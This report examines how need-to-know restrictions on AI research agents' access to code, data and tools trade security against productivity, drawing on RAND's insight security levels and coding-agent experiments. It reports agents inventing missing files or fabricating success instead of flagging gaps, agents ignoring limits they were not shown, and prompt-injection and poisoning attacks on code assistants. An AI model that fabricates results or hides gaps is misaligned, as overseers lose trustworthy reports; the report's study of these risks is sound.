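# The productivity cost of restricting AI research agents' context and tool access

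## What would be restricted, why, and how the cost is measured

Companies that develop advanced AI systems use those systems in their own research. A research agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to write code, start experiments, read the results and choose the next step, with little human help. Such agents often have broad permission to read their company's code, data and past results, some of which is secret. Limiting each agent to what its current task needs would protect the secrets but might make the agent less useful. Evidence on how much less useful is patchy.

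### What an agent can read and run

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the common loop, in which the agent reasons about what to do, calls a tool, observes the result and reasons again, until it completes the task or hits a resource limit. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and runs the loop. The context is everything in the model's input when it acts (instructions, files it has read, tool outputs, notes).

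A laboratory can restrict an agent's access to four things: the codebase, data (training text, evaluation sets and logs), the record of past experiments, and tools. An agent might get a single directory instead of the whole codebase. The experiment record holds settings, results and notes on what failed, and a list of failed approaches can save a competitor months. The tools are a shell (a command line from which the agent runs programs), a network connection, computing power, and search over internal documents and chat. These categories overlap because a shell can open any file that the agent's account can read, and a single internal search can turn up code, data and old results.

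An agent's access is what it may read or run, and its context is what has actually reached the model. An agent may have permission to read an enormous repository but open only six files. Baek and colleagues, at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, deliberately built this difference into their tests. They left the test environment unfiltered, so a code repository held unrelated files and old history as well as the relevant files, and what entered the context depended on which tools the agent called and how.

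The productivity loss from a restriction depends on whether the agent needed what was removed. Removing access to a file that the agent would never have opened doesn't change the work. But if the file contains a required fact, meaning one that an edit or experiment must agree with to be correct, removing it may cause the task to fail. In principle, a laboratory could cut most of an agent's access with almost no loss if it knew beforehand which small part the agent would need, but agents often discover what they need by looking around.

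### Why wide access is a leak

The restrictions would protect algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed plan for protecting them. It distinguishes insights from model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model. A company can lock weights on a few servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some of the most valuable could be explained in a phone call. Insights are also useful for more than one model. Someone who steals a training method, and has enough computing power and engineers, can apply it to every later model, whereas stolen weights let the thief run only the model they came from. RAND cites estimates that algorithmic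 improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The RAND team lists "autocomplete and code assistant leakage" among the 44 routes by which an insight can escape. In this scenario, a company trains a coding assistant on its full codebase, or lets the assistant retrieve files from all of it. An employee without permission to open a certain repository asks the assistant for help with something related, and the assistant's suggestion reproduces the protected implementation. This can happen without a break-in because the assistant has broader permissions than the employee.

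The mechanism behind this route is more convincing than the examples Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give. One is CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an outside attacker extract code and secrets from private repositories by planting instructions for the assistant. In the other, a 2021 experiment, researchers poisoned an autocompleter's training files so that it suggested insecure code. Neither involves an in-house assistant carrying material from one team to another. However, the RAND team reports that security practitioners at frontier AI companies regard this route as a growing concern.

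Ordinary businesses have the same problem. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs on company-wide credentials, so a developer without access to a repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare explains that a colleague with access to patient records can build an agent and share it, which gives the recipient access to the records too.

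The evidence so far suggests that instructing an agent to be discreet is unlikely to be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail tests of keeping track of who may see what, and that the failures compound as conversations lengthen. It attributes this partly to training with one user at a time. Baek and colleagues ran three agents through 12 routine tasks with no attacker present, and no agent completed all of them both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but read things they did not need or sent information to the wrong people. These were office, customer-service and software-operations tasks, so the results apply to research agents only by analogy. Still, they help explain why a security team would rather remove access than rely on the model's judgement.

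### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level is matched to a stronger adversary than the last and includes everything in the levels below it. The levels rely mainly on compartments, which are bounded sets of code, data and documents that only listed people can open. Under the need-to-know rule, a person gets access to a compartment only if their current task requires it.

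| Level | Adversary it is meant to stop | Rule on compartments |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None; any employee who can log in can read any insight |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, which managers and team leads uphold by habit |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Documented compartments with codewords and authorisation lists, which the login system enforces |
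| ISL4 | State-backed teams of about 100 specialists with up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; no external cloud-based AI code assistants for sensitive work |
| ISL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Physically isolated facilities; staff in the most sensitive compartments work in one compartment only |

The ISL4 rule on assistants covers only tools that communicate with a third-party vendor. A laboratory that runs its own model on its own machines could keep its agents at ISL4, but would then have to decide what those agents may read. The framework gives little direct guidance on this, since its authorisation lists name individuals, roles and groups of staff. Extending the lists to agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a researcher excluded from a compartment could otherwise reach its contents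 through an assistant that has access.

The levels are based on expert judgement. The RAND team asked 20 specialists, one of whom is listed under AI research in the published breakdown, which attacks were feasible and which defences would hold. This produced a scale of protection but no estimate of lost productivity, and the specialists disagreed about whether the heavier measures are worth their drawbacks.

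### Dr. Chen's request

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels by following one request through all of them. At a fictional company, FrontierOrg, the Training Process team has developed a recipe of techniques and settings that trains a model to a given capability with far less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, on the Data Curation team, is helping to decide what data to prioritise next and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the composition of the training data.

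With no security rules, Dr. Chen messages a colleague on Slack, and the colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of people can see. She downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company has encrypted and logged its communications, and Dr. Chen reads the recipe in a central repository. She can still read all of it, and so could anyone who stole any employee's login.

At ISL2 she can no longer open that repository. She asks her manager, who asks the Training Process lead. The lead sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe.

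ISL3 turns the custom into a formal system. The two teams' compartments now have codewords, ALPINE for Training Process and SUMMIT for Data Curation. The owner of ALPINE authorises a mediated transfer, in which a checked summary is sent instead of the original material. A researcher with ALPINE clearance writes the summary, the company logs the transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer. The copy carries a marker unique to its recipient, and the operating system on SUMMIT's machines tags every document in which Dr. Chen uses it, so that the export restrictions also apply to those documents.

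By ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are allowed to see that it exists but not any technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it is carried on removable media, under a two-person rule, to a physical handover point.

At every level from ISL2 to ISL5, she receives a summary of the same relationship, and its content hardly changes. Nearly all the information loss in this story happens between ISL1 and ISL2, when she stops seeing the recipe. The higher levels add people, checks and waiting. This suggests two separate productivity costs, one from not having the material and one from the procedure for getting a substitute. The story also assumes that the summary answers her question, which may not be true.

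### An agent in her place

Suppose now that Data Curation gives a research agent the job of comparing several mixtures of training data in small trial runs and recommending one.

With open access, the agent searches the training code, finds the recipe's configuration, copies the settings into its trial runs and compares the mixtures under realistic conditions. But anyone on Data Curation who can read the agent's output, or ask it a follow-up question, can then get the recipe too. A laboratory at ISL3 would therefore have to deny the agent access to the configuration.

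Dr. Chen asked one question, and people could spend an afternoon answering it. An agent's questions come up as it works through the loop, such as which batch size to use, which version of the text-processing code to run, or whether an earlier run already tried this mixture. If an ALPINE researcher has to write each answer and an owner has to approve it, the agent will spend most of its time waiting. More likely, it will work from one summary that somebody wrote before it started, guessing what it would need.

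Dr. Chen also knew there was a recipe to ask about. A new agent has its context and its parametric memory, which is what the model knows from training. If the recipe is in neither, the agent may fill the gap with standard published settings. The trial runs will finish and the charts will look normal, but the recommended mixture may be a poor one for the recipe even if it is the best one for the published settings.

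Someone also has to decide what access each task needs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies typically fix an agent's permissions when they set it up. The paper proposes a permission ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows the permissions to the current task, and a ban on dangerous combinations. It includes 600 synthetic office tasks, each labelled with the minimum permissions it requires out of 15. People can write such labels in advance for routine tasks in finance or customer support, but when an agent is looking for the cause of a failed training run, the minimum may be clear only after it has found the cause.

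An agent is in one respect easier to confine than a person, who cannot be made to forget. RAND's ISL5 rule against working in two top compartments limits how much any one person knows. With agents, a laboratory can start one copy of a model inside ALPINE and another inside SUMMIT, share no context between them, and delete each context afterwards. This works only if the laboratory does not train later models on the transcripts, because training could move ALPINE's contents into parametric memory, where file permissions do not apply. The RAND framework already includes control over the use of sensitive insights as training data at ISL2.

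### Measuring the loss

The simplest way to measure lost productivity is to count the tasks completed. Coding studies usually report this as the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's final code passes all the tests. Other measures are the elapsed time from start to finish, including any wait for approval, and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts are a rough proxy for computing cost.

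Experiments on agents seldom involve a person, so it is easy to leave out the hours people spend writing summaries, approving requests, answering the agent's questions and repairing its work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 research systems and five prominent commercial agents, finds that the commercial products often leave users to choose between approving actions one by one, which takes a lot of attention, and trusting an automatic reviewer over which they have little control.

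The remaining measure is wrong work that looks finished. It needs separate treatment because such work can hide a loss that would otherwise show up in the other measures. In an invented example, an agent with full access gets 60 of 100 tasks right, gets 5 wrong without anyone noticing, and visibly fails on 35. Under restriction, it gets 54 right and 11 wrong unnoticed, and still visibly fails on 35. A manager who counts finished tasks sees 65 in both cases and concludes that the restriction had not reduced productivity. But the share of accepted results that are wrong has risen from 5 in 65, about 8 per cent, to 11 in 65, about 17 per cent. In research, these errors then spread because later experiments build on the accepted results.

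Baek and colleagues examined the full sequence of steps their agents took, because some agents' claims did not match their actions and a correct final output could hide earlier mishandling of data. They also scored task success separately from data safety, because an agent that fails early leaks nothing and can look safe for that reason alone. A study of restrictions that scored only leaks would also make agents that fail early look safe.

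No single measure is enough, because measures can move in opposite directions. A confined agent may read fewer files and so use fewer tokens while failing more tasks. Or it may keep its resolve rate but take twice as long, because it has to work out by experiment what it could have read in a minute. Percentages can also be misread, since a fall in the resolve rate from 60 to 54 per cent is a drop of six percentage points but a loss of a tenth of the agent's successes. If each attempt costs the same as before, each correct result costs about 11 per cent more (60 divided by 54), assuming someone catches all the failures.

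The right comparison is between the same agent on the same task with and without the restriction. Both conditions should use the same model and harness, with enough repeated runs to average out chance. Comparing a restricted agent with a human researcher, or with no agent at all, tests whether agents are worth having, which is a different question. Comparing agents inside a compartment with agents outside it is also misleading if the two groups get different work. The restricted agent should have whatever a sensible laboratory would give it, such as a note that some material is off limits and a way to ask for it, because otherwise the experiment measures the effect of a careless restriction.

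Deleting a fact from the context can lower an agent's resolve rate more than withdrawing access would, because an agent with access does not always find the fact. Suppose that losing a certain fact lowers the resolve rate by 40 points, and that an agent with full access would have found it in only half its runs. Withdrawing access then lowers the rate by roughly 20 points. The drop could be smaller still, or the rate could even rise, if the files that the agent loses include some that would have misled it.

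## Experiments that withhold facts from coding agents

Researchers can measure the effect of a missing fact by removing it from an agent's task and counting what fails. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues did this in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), using seven model families and several harnesses. Their agents did ordinary software work, not AI research, but much of a research agent's job is also editing code that has to be consistent with other code.

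### The required-facts model

Suppose an agent has to rewrite the function that checks a program's configuration file. The new version must match the tests, the function name that other files use, and the format that the running program expects. The agent can get each of these facts into its context by reading a file or receiving the text from the harness, or the model may have learned it in training.

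Mohammadi and colleagues write C for the set of facts that an edit requires, R for the facts in the context when the agent makes the edit, and K for the facts in the model's parametric memory. The shortfall, which they call coherence debt, is the number of facts in C that are in neither R nor K:

D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

If an edit requires five facts, and two are in the context and another is in memory, D is 2. D doesn't depend on whether a fact comes from the context or from memory. A compartment shrinks R, so on this model it does damage only when it removes facts that K doesn't cover.

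Two correct patches for the same bug can require different facts, so which facts an agent needs depends on the approach it chooses. This makes it even harder to decide beforehand what the agent should be allowed to read. Mohammadi and colleagues could list the required facts because their task instructions specified the approach.

### With the facts and without them

The researchers invented four software libraries, each in a different programming language, so that the agents could not rely on memory. They also wrote rules for updating code from version 1 of each library to version 2. In the Python library, for example, the setting `strict = True` becomes `mode = 'strict'`. Each update had 12 requirements that a program could check.

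The 154 runs that got a description of the task but no files or tools met none of the 12 requirements. In another 300 runs, the prompt also contained the list of changes and the source files, and 299 of them met at least 9 requirements.

Nobody would expect a model to guess invented rules, and Mohammadi and colleagues treat this contrast as a calibration of their method. Even with all the facts in the prompt, only 213 of the 300 runs met all 12 requirements. An estimate of how much a restriction lowers performance has to start from that 71 per cent baseline.

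Agents can sometimes guess a withheld fact if it follows a convention. The new version of a fifth invented library resembled a design common in other programming languages. Without seeing the rules, models from five families most often met 3 of its 12 requirements. In a laboratory, an agent could probably fill in standard practice the same way. It is much less likely to guess an algorithmic insight, which is valuable largely because it is not standard practice.

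The researchers also used a real library, Pydantic, which the models had probably seen in training. Without any files, 32 of 36 runs passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed the library and its parts, which left the task the same but made memorised names useless. After the renaming, 66 of 70 runs, across all seven model families, passed the same 24 tests, so memory of the public library had accounted for about 29 of the earlier passes.

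### Removing facts one at a time

A real compartment would usually remove only some of the facts that a task requires. To study partial losses, Mohammadi and colleagues built tasks from eight separate units, each with three Python files. The first file stated a secret number, the second calculated a value from it, and the third calculated another value from the second file's result. Each unit had four tests, for a total of 32 per task.

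In some units of one experiment, the researchers withheld the number from the agent doing the work. In another experiment, they removed it from the workspace by deleting the file or replacing its contents with a stub of the same length. They also hid the tests in the second experiment because the tests contained the expected values.

| Units with the number withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
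| Tests passed, number kept from the agent (mean) | 32 | 24 | 16.7 | 8 | 0 |
| Tests passed, number removed from the workspace (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Tests that depend only on the remaining units | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

There were six runs for each condition. Withholding a number cost the tests that depended on it and almost nothing else.

The loss was proportional partly because the experiment used eight independent units, so a wrong value in one could not break another. The result does show that agents carried on and did the remaining units correctly. Within a unit, however, one missing number spoiled all three files and failed all four tests. In a training codebase, a single setting might feed into data loading, the model and the evaluation, so one missing fact could spoil most of the work. The loss depends on how much work relies on the missing facts, and their number alone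 may be a poor guide to it.

Once a fact was present, its position hardly mattered. The researchers put irrelevant text between a fact and the instruction that used it, up to 128,000 characters for an agent with tools and up to 200,000 for models without tools. The models solved every task at every distance, but almost none when the fact was missing. In a longer test, an agent read 16 coding rules once and then did up to 96 unrelated tasks. It followed every rule to the end without rereading them, while its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. That test had only seven runs, and because the scores were at their maximum, these experiments could have missed a small effect. Still, they suggest that a laboratory could give an agent its facts in a briefing at the start, if the briefing's writer knew which facts to include.

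Extra computing effort did not make up for missing facts either. Mohammadi and colleagues compared six combinations of model and harness on tasks with nothing withheld. All 144 runs passed every test, but total input tokens ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million. The combination that used the fewest tokens made five tool calls and the one that used the most made 79, and the harness resent the conversation to the model on each turn. When the researchers tested five of the combinations with facts withheld, scores fell to between 50 and 53 per cent with half the facts missing and to zero with all of them missing, and the combinations that used more tokens recovered nothing extra.

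However, the secret numbers were arbitrary and existed nowhere else, so an agent could not rediscover them. A research agent that cannot read the best learning rate for a model can try several and find a good one. The restriction would then take more time and computing power, but the task might still succeed. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often restricted agents fail and miss some of the delay.

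*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar waste of effort on more varied tasks. The researchers adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing sales reports, and made parts of the instructions vague or left them out. When the vague or missing details concerned the inputs, the data source or how to submit the result, agents used about 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, and succeeded no more often. The researchers suggest that agents used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources.

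### From failed tests to unfinished tasks

When the share of tests an agent passes falls in proportion to the facts withheld, the share of tasks it finishes falls much more steeply. In the experiments with secret numbers, an agent missing two of the eight numbers still passed three-quarters of the tests but could not complete the task.

Suppose a task requires 20 facts, and each lies inside the agent's compartment with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The agent cannot get the missing facts from memory or by asking. On average it has 19 facts, and if the same number of tests depends on each fact, it passes about 95 per cent of the tests. But the chance that it has all 20 facts is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The agent would fail to finish nearly two-thirds of such tasks even if it never made a mistake of its own.

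| Facts the task requires | All present, if each is present with probability 0.95 | All present, if each is present with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Each fact would have to be present about 99.5 per cent of the time for nine out of ten of the 20-fact tasks to have all 20 facts.

Assuming that facts are missing independently of one another is pessimistic. If 95 per cent of tasks have all their facts inside the compartment and the other 5 per cent have none, the average fact is still present 95 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of the tasks can be finished. A compartment boundary that follows the natural divisions of the work therefore blocks far fewer tasks than one that cuts across them. Nobody in these experiments counted how many facts a typical change to a laboratory's training code requires, so the table shows how the loss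 grows with the number of facts needed, but not how large it is for real work.

A similarly steep drop appears in tasks from real codebases. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, took 150 coding tasks from public repositories and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. An agent could use a tool to ask a simulated colleague for the missing facts, and it needed all of them to pass. With full information, four leading models of early 2026 passed between 67 and 85 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they passed between 1 and 9 per cent, and they obtained roughly a quarter to a third of the missing facts.

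This is close to a worst case because Trinh and colleagues chose facts that an agent could not guess or find by searching, and kept only tasks that models almost always failed without those facts. Under a real restriction, agents would still have everything they need for many tasks.

### What agents do about the gap

For compartments, the most important result is whether agents report a missing fact or make one up. An agent that stops and names the missing file takes a few minutes of someone's time, and a manager can then decide whether to grant access. If the agent makes up a value instead, its work looks finished even though it lacked a fact it needed.

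Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every required fact and recorded how six combinations of model and harness responded. Opus, Fable, Sonnet and Haiku are models from Anthropic's Claude family.

| Model | Harness | Runs that reported being blocked | What the agent did in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Claude Code | 8 of 8 | There were no others |
| Fable | Claude Code | 6 of 8 | Carried on without the file in 2 |
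| Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 of 8 | Carried on without the file in 6 |
| Haiku | Claude Code | 1 of 8 | Created the missing file in 3, carried on without it in 4 |
| GPT-5 | Codex CLI | 0 of 8 | Carried on without the file in all 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | opencode | 0 of 6 | Carried on without the file in all 6 |

Overall, agents reported the missing file in 17 of 46 runs. In the other 29, they invented the file or went ahead without it. The GLM result deserves less weight because the researchers dropped that combination of model and harness from another withholding experiment after the harness searched for files outside the agent's own directory.

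Telling an agent that a fact has been withheld may not be enough to make it report the gap. In a separate set of 96 runs with Haiku, some of the placeholder files stated that the value had been withheld for a trial. Haiku reported being blocked in only 13 runs, and the notice made no detectable difference. Other models might respond better, since Haiku was one of the weakest at reporting a gap.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that an agent's tendency to report gaps is a property of its model. The results for the four Claude models support this, because all four ran in the same harness but ranged from reporting the gap in one of eight runs to reporting it in all eight. But the GPT and GLM models each ran in a different harness, so their results could reflect the model, the harness or both. Huang and colleagues tested every pairing of five models with four harnesses and found that requests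 for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. A laboratory could therefore change how often its agents report gaps by changing only the harness.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks with faults that only someone else could fix, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6 per cent of runs the agent collected enough evidence to know that it needed help, yet 34.0 per cent of runs continued until they reached the step limit. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced that share to 6.7 per cent. The benefit varied by model, and one model rarely used the tool. About a third of the requests for help described the agent's progress only partly, so the person taking over would have to reconstruct some of it.

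Training may also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about missing facts and penalised it for irrelevant questions. The model got better at asking and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on coding tasks, so the skill seems to transfer between types of task.

Without such measures, a supervisor may not learn about the gap from the agent's report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how many questions about the state of a task readers could answer. Readers with the full record of the run answered 92.7 per cent, but those with only the agent's reports answered 52.0 per cent. The agents answered 93.6 per cent when asked directly. A supervisor who asks the agent which values it assumed should therefore learn much more than one who only reads the closing message.

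*Failure as a Process* (2026) finds that coding agents fabricated success in 26 per cent of their failed runs, starting when the run could no longer recover. Those failures had many causes besides missing information. If the same rate applied to failures caused by a restriction, every 20 additional failures would include about five that the agent presented as successes.

Agents can lack rules as well as data. When Huang and colleagues omitted or blurred the limits on what an agent was allowed to do, the share of completed tasks fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the intended limits fell by 73.0 points. In a laboratory, an agent that has not seen a rule against training on a certain evaluation set could train on it, finish the experiment and report a high score that makes the comparison invalid.

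### Dividing the work between agents

A laboratory that compartmentalizes information could split a job among several agents, each with access to part of the material. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a version of this using subagents, which are agents that the main agent launches to do part of the job. One task was to update two connected applications in which many facts had to agree across files. The other was to fix 12 independent bugs.

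On the connected task, OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 runs with subagents and in 3 of 3 with a single agent. Claude succeeded in 1 of 6 runs with subagents and in 1 of 3 with a single agent. On the independent fixes, both succeeded in all three runs with either setup, and Claude took 30 per cent less time with subagents.

These results fit the required-facts model, because a subagent can miss a fact that another one holds, but there are too few runs to rely on. If splitting the work made no difference, chance would produce a contrast as strong as Codex's about one time in eight. Mohammadi and colleagues call these results exploratory.

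*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a larger comparison, supports the idea that the results of splitting a software project among agents depend on where the work is divided. Splitting the project but keeping closely related work together produced an average pass rate of 68.1 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for working in sequence, and took 45 per cent less time. Dividing the work file by file produced a pass rate of 57.7 per cent, and letting agents organise themselves produced 54.1 per cent.

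A security team instead divides work by sensitivity. In RAND's example, the training recipe and the choice of training data are in separate compartments because each is sensitive, even though the best data depends on the recipe. The small experiments suggest there is a loss when interdependent work is split like this.

### When extra material does harm

The required-facts model does not imply that an agent should see everything. When Mohammadi and colleagues added irrelevant documents that the agent could skip, its success rate did not fall. When they put irrelevant code inside files that the agent had to edit, Claude's successes fell from 2 of 3 runs to 1 of 6, and Codex's from 2 of 3 to 2 of 6. The samples are again very small, but the results suggest that hiding unrelated documents would have little effect on productivity, while removing clutter from necessary files might help.

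Wrong instructions had a much clearer effect. The researchers built a project in which a written coding standard could match or contradict the existing code. Agents given a correct standard wrote every contested piece of code in the better way. Agents given no standard did so 33 per cent of the time, by following the existing code, and agents given an outdated standard that required the worse way never did. The comparison covered 3,385 decisions, with ten runs in each condition.

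D would be zero in both the correct and the outdated case, because the agent had the relevant information each time. Counting facts does not show which source the agent will believe. An agent that cannot see the original code also cannot tell when a document about it is out of date, so a stale summary passed into a compartment could do more damage than no summary.

### SWE-bench and a laboratory's unpublished code

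Mohammadi and colleagues built almost all of these tasks themselves, and most were migrations from one version of a library to another. They did not find the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from popular open-source projects.

The researchers could not list the required facts for real bugs, so they measured what the agent had read instead. For each file that an agent edited, they found the files connected to it by import statements (lines that let one file use another's code) and calculated what share of them the agent had read shortly before the edit. If reading the connected files mattered, successful runs should have scored higher. Across 122 usable runs, a successful run outscored a failed one about 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

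The researchers withheld nothing from these agents, so this null result is not evidence that restrictions are harmless. It may only reflect a poor score. In tasks where the researchers knew the true connections, import statements revealed 40 per cent of them, and 60 per cent of the connections inferred from import statements were wrong. Missing information can also increase reading, as in the deletion experiments, where agents tried to read the missing file more often as more facts were removed. Some then wrote the file themselves and read it back, which gave them a perfect score until the researchers corrected for it. A laboratory that tried to work out an agent's minimum access from a log of the files it opened would face the same problems.

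The other possible explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that the models already knew the projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models small parts of each bug report, without any code. Each model recalled details that the text did not contain for more than 65 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the researchers disguised the projects by changing names, reordering code and rewriting some passages without changing what the code did, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

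Some recent models remember a lot of public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to rebuild 186 public programs from specifications and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50 per cent on 24 to 30 programs, while eight other models never did. Programs with a large overlap did not always work.

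A laboratory's unpublished code should be much less familiar to a model than a famous public project, unless the laboratory has trained the model on that code. For unfamiliar code, K covers fewer of the required facts and R has to cover more, so the same restriction should do more damage. Studies of context on public repositories may therefore understate the loss.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* found that disguising projects did not reduce agents' success rate on tasks created after the models' release, but made the agents do more work. On older tasks, more than four-fifths of the extra actions went on exploring the project. Agents seem to make up for what they don't remember by exploring, and a strict need-to-know rule takes away much of their ability to do so.

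A laboratory's code is also likely to mix private work with modified public libraries, and a model's memory of the public versions can mislead it. When Mohammadi and colleagues renamed only 5 of 19 symbols in a familiar library, models used the new name correctly for 30 per cent of the changed symbols. When they renamed ten or more, models did so for 18 per cent and often used the old and new names in the same file. An agent inside a compartment could easily treat a private version of a library as the public one it remembers, especially if it cannot open the files that show the difference.

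## Studies on real repositories: when more context helps and when it does not

Even if agents fail when facts are missing, they may not need the whole repository. Most studies on real repositories vary what goes into the agent's context, and they have found mixed results from adding more. There is much less direct evidence about limiting what an agent can access, as a need-to-know rule does.

### How researchers build and score the tasks

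Most of these studies use SWE-bench or benchmarks that follow its design. Researchers build each task from a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's developers accepted in response. They restore the repository to its state just before that change. The agent gets the restored code and the text of the report or request, and has to write its own change without seeing the developers' solution or the tests that will score its work.

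The agent resolves the task only if its code passes every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' change, so they check whether the agent made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' change, so they check whether the agent broke anything else.

Hidden tests can also require things that nobody told the agent. In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tests they had taken from real projects and revised them for 88 of 120 tasks. Some tests required a particular file location or the exact wording of an error message, neither of which was in the request. Such flaws lower the resolve rate whether or not the agent has broad access, so comparisons between two conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

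### The whole repository in one prompt

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, removed the agent's tools and gave the model the repository as one long prompt. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts up to two million tokens, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The full repository fitted for only 21 per cent of the tasks. After the researchers deleted comments, tests and files in other programming languages, it fitted for 85 per cent. For the rest, the model used only the directory listing and the bug report to rank the files by likely relevance, and the researchers included as many of the top-ranked files as would fit.

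| Method | Resolve rate, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Resolve rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository in the prompt, no tools | 38.0% | 50.8% |
| Agentless, which finds and repairs the fault in fixed steps | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| CodeAct, an agent that explores with tools | 18.8% | 46.4% |

The long prompt scored highest with both models, but its lead over Agentless shrank from 6 points to 3 with the newer one. CodeAct's low score with Gemini 1.5 Pro may partly reflect a poor match between the two, since CodeAct reached 58.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, higher than any long-prompt result. The long prompt cost about $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Models and prices have changed a great deal since then.

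All three methods could use the full repository, so the comparison shows whether it is better to read everything at once or to search for the relevant parts. It does not estimate what an agent would lose if some of the repository were off limits.

Some results suggest that the extra code made the tasks harder. In a test on 100 tasks, leaving in the comments and other explanatory text lowered the resolve rate from 32 to 27 per cent. The rate was 32 per cent when the files that needed changing were at the front of a one-million-token prompt, and 26 per cent when they were at the end. Mohammadi and colleagues, who used newer models and much shorter prompts, found that position had almost no effect.

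Jiang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro read the whole repository and choose six files, from which a model then wrote the fix. When Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the fix, the resolve rate was 39.2 per cent, about the same as with the whole repository in the prompt. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote it, the rate rose to 48.6 per cent. Six files were thus about as useful as the whole repository, as long as a model that had seen the whole repository chose them.

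In 75 of the 500 tasks, even that model's six files left out one that the real fix changed. With ten files, the number fell to 56, and pooling eight attempts reduced it to 47.

Smaller models did far worse with long prompts. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) built 64,000-token prompts that always included every file the real fix changed, along with other code found by keyword search. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7 per cent of 100 tasks, and GPT-5 nano resolved none. When GPT-5 nano worked as an agent with a command line, it resolved 31 per cent.

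Part of the problem was that many of the patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. Jiang and colleagues avoided line numbers, told the model to reason in steps and to repeat the relevant code before fixing it, and picked the best of eight attempts. When they dropped the step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro's resolve rate in the 100-task test fell from 32 to 9 per cent. The very low scores that Raju and colleagues report may therefore be due as much to their prompts as to the amount of code.

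Raju and colleagues also counted the tokens in agent runs. With DeepSeek R1, successful runs averaged 8,538 tokens and failed runs 15,554. With Qwen3-32B, the averages were 8,854 and 17,627. Longer context may have caused the failures, but hard bugs also take more reading and are harder for the agent to fix, and an agent that has misunderstood a bug may keep searching for longer. The researchers did not vary the length of these runs, so the counts cannot show which explanation is right.

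The counts show that an agent with access to a whole repository can fix a real bug after reading a tiny part of it. This may be less true of longer tasks, where agents build up much larger contexts.

### How much code a fix requires

*ContextBench* (2026) directly estimates how much code an agent needs. Experienced developers annotated 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories, starting from the accepted fix and tracing the other code someone would have to understand to write it. To check a selection of code, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code from the repository and accepted the selection if at least one of several attempts produced a working fix. If GPT-5 kept failing, three annotators agreed on a final version, so some selections never passed this check.

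The selections total 522,115 lines in 4,548 files, or about 460 lines in four files per task. The benchmark favours hard tasks whose changes are spread across a repository, so fixing an ordinary bug probably requires less context.

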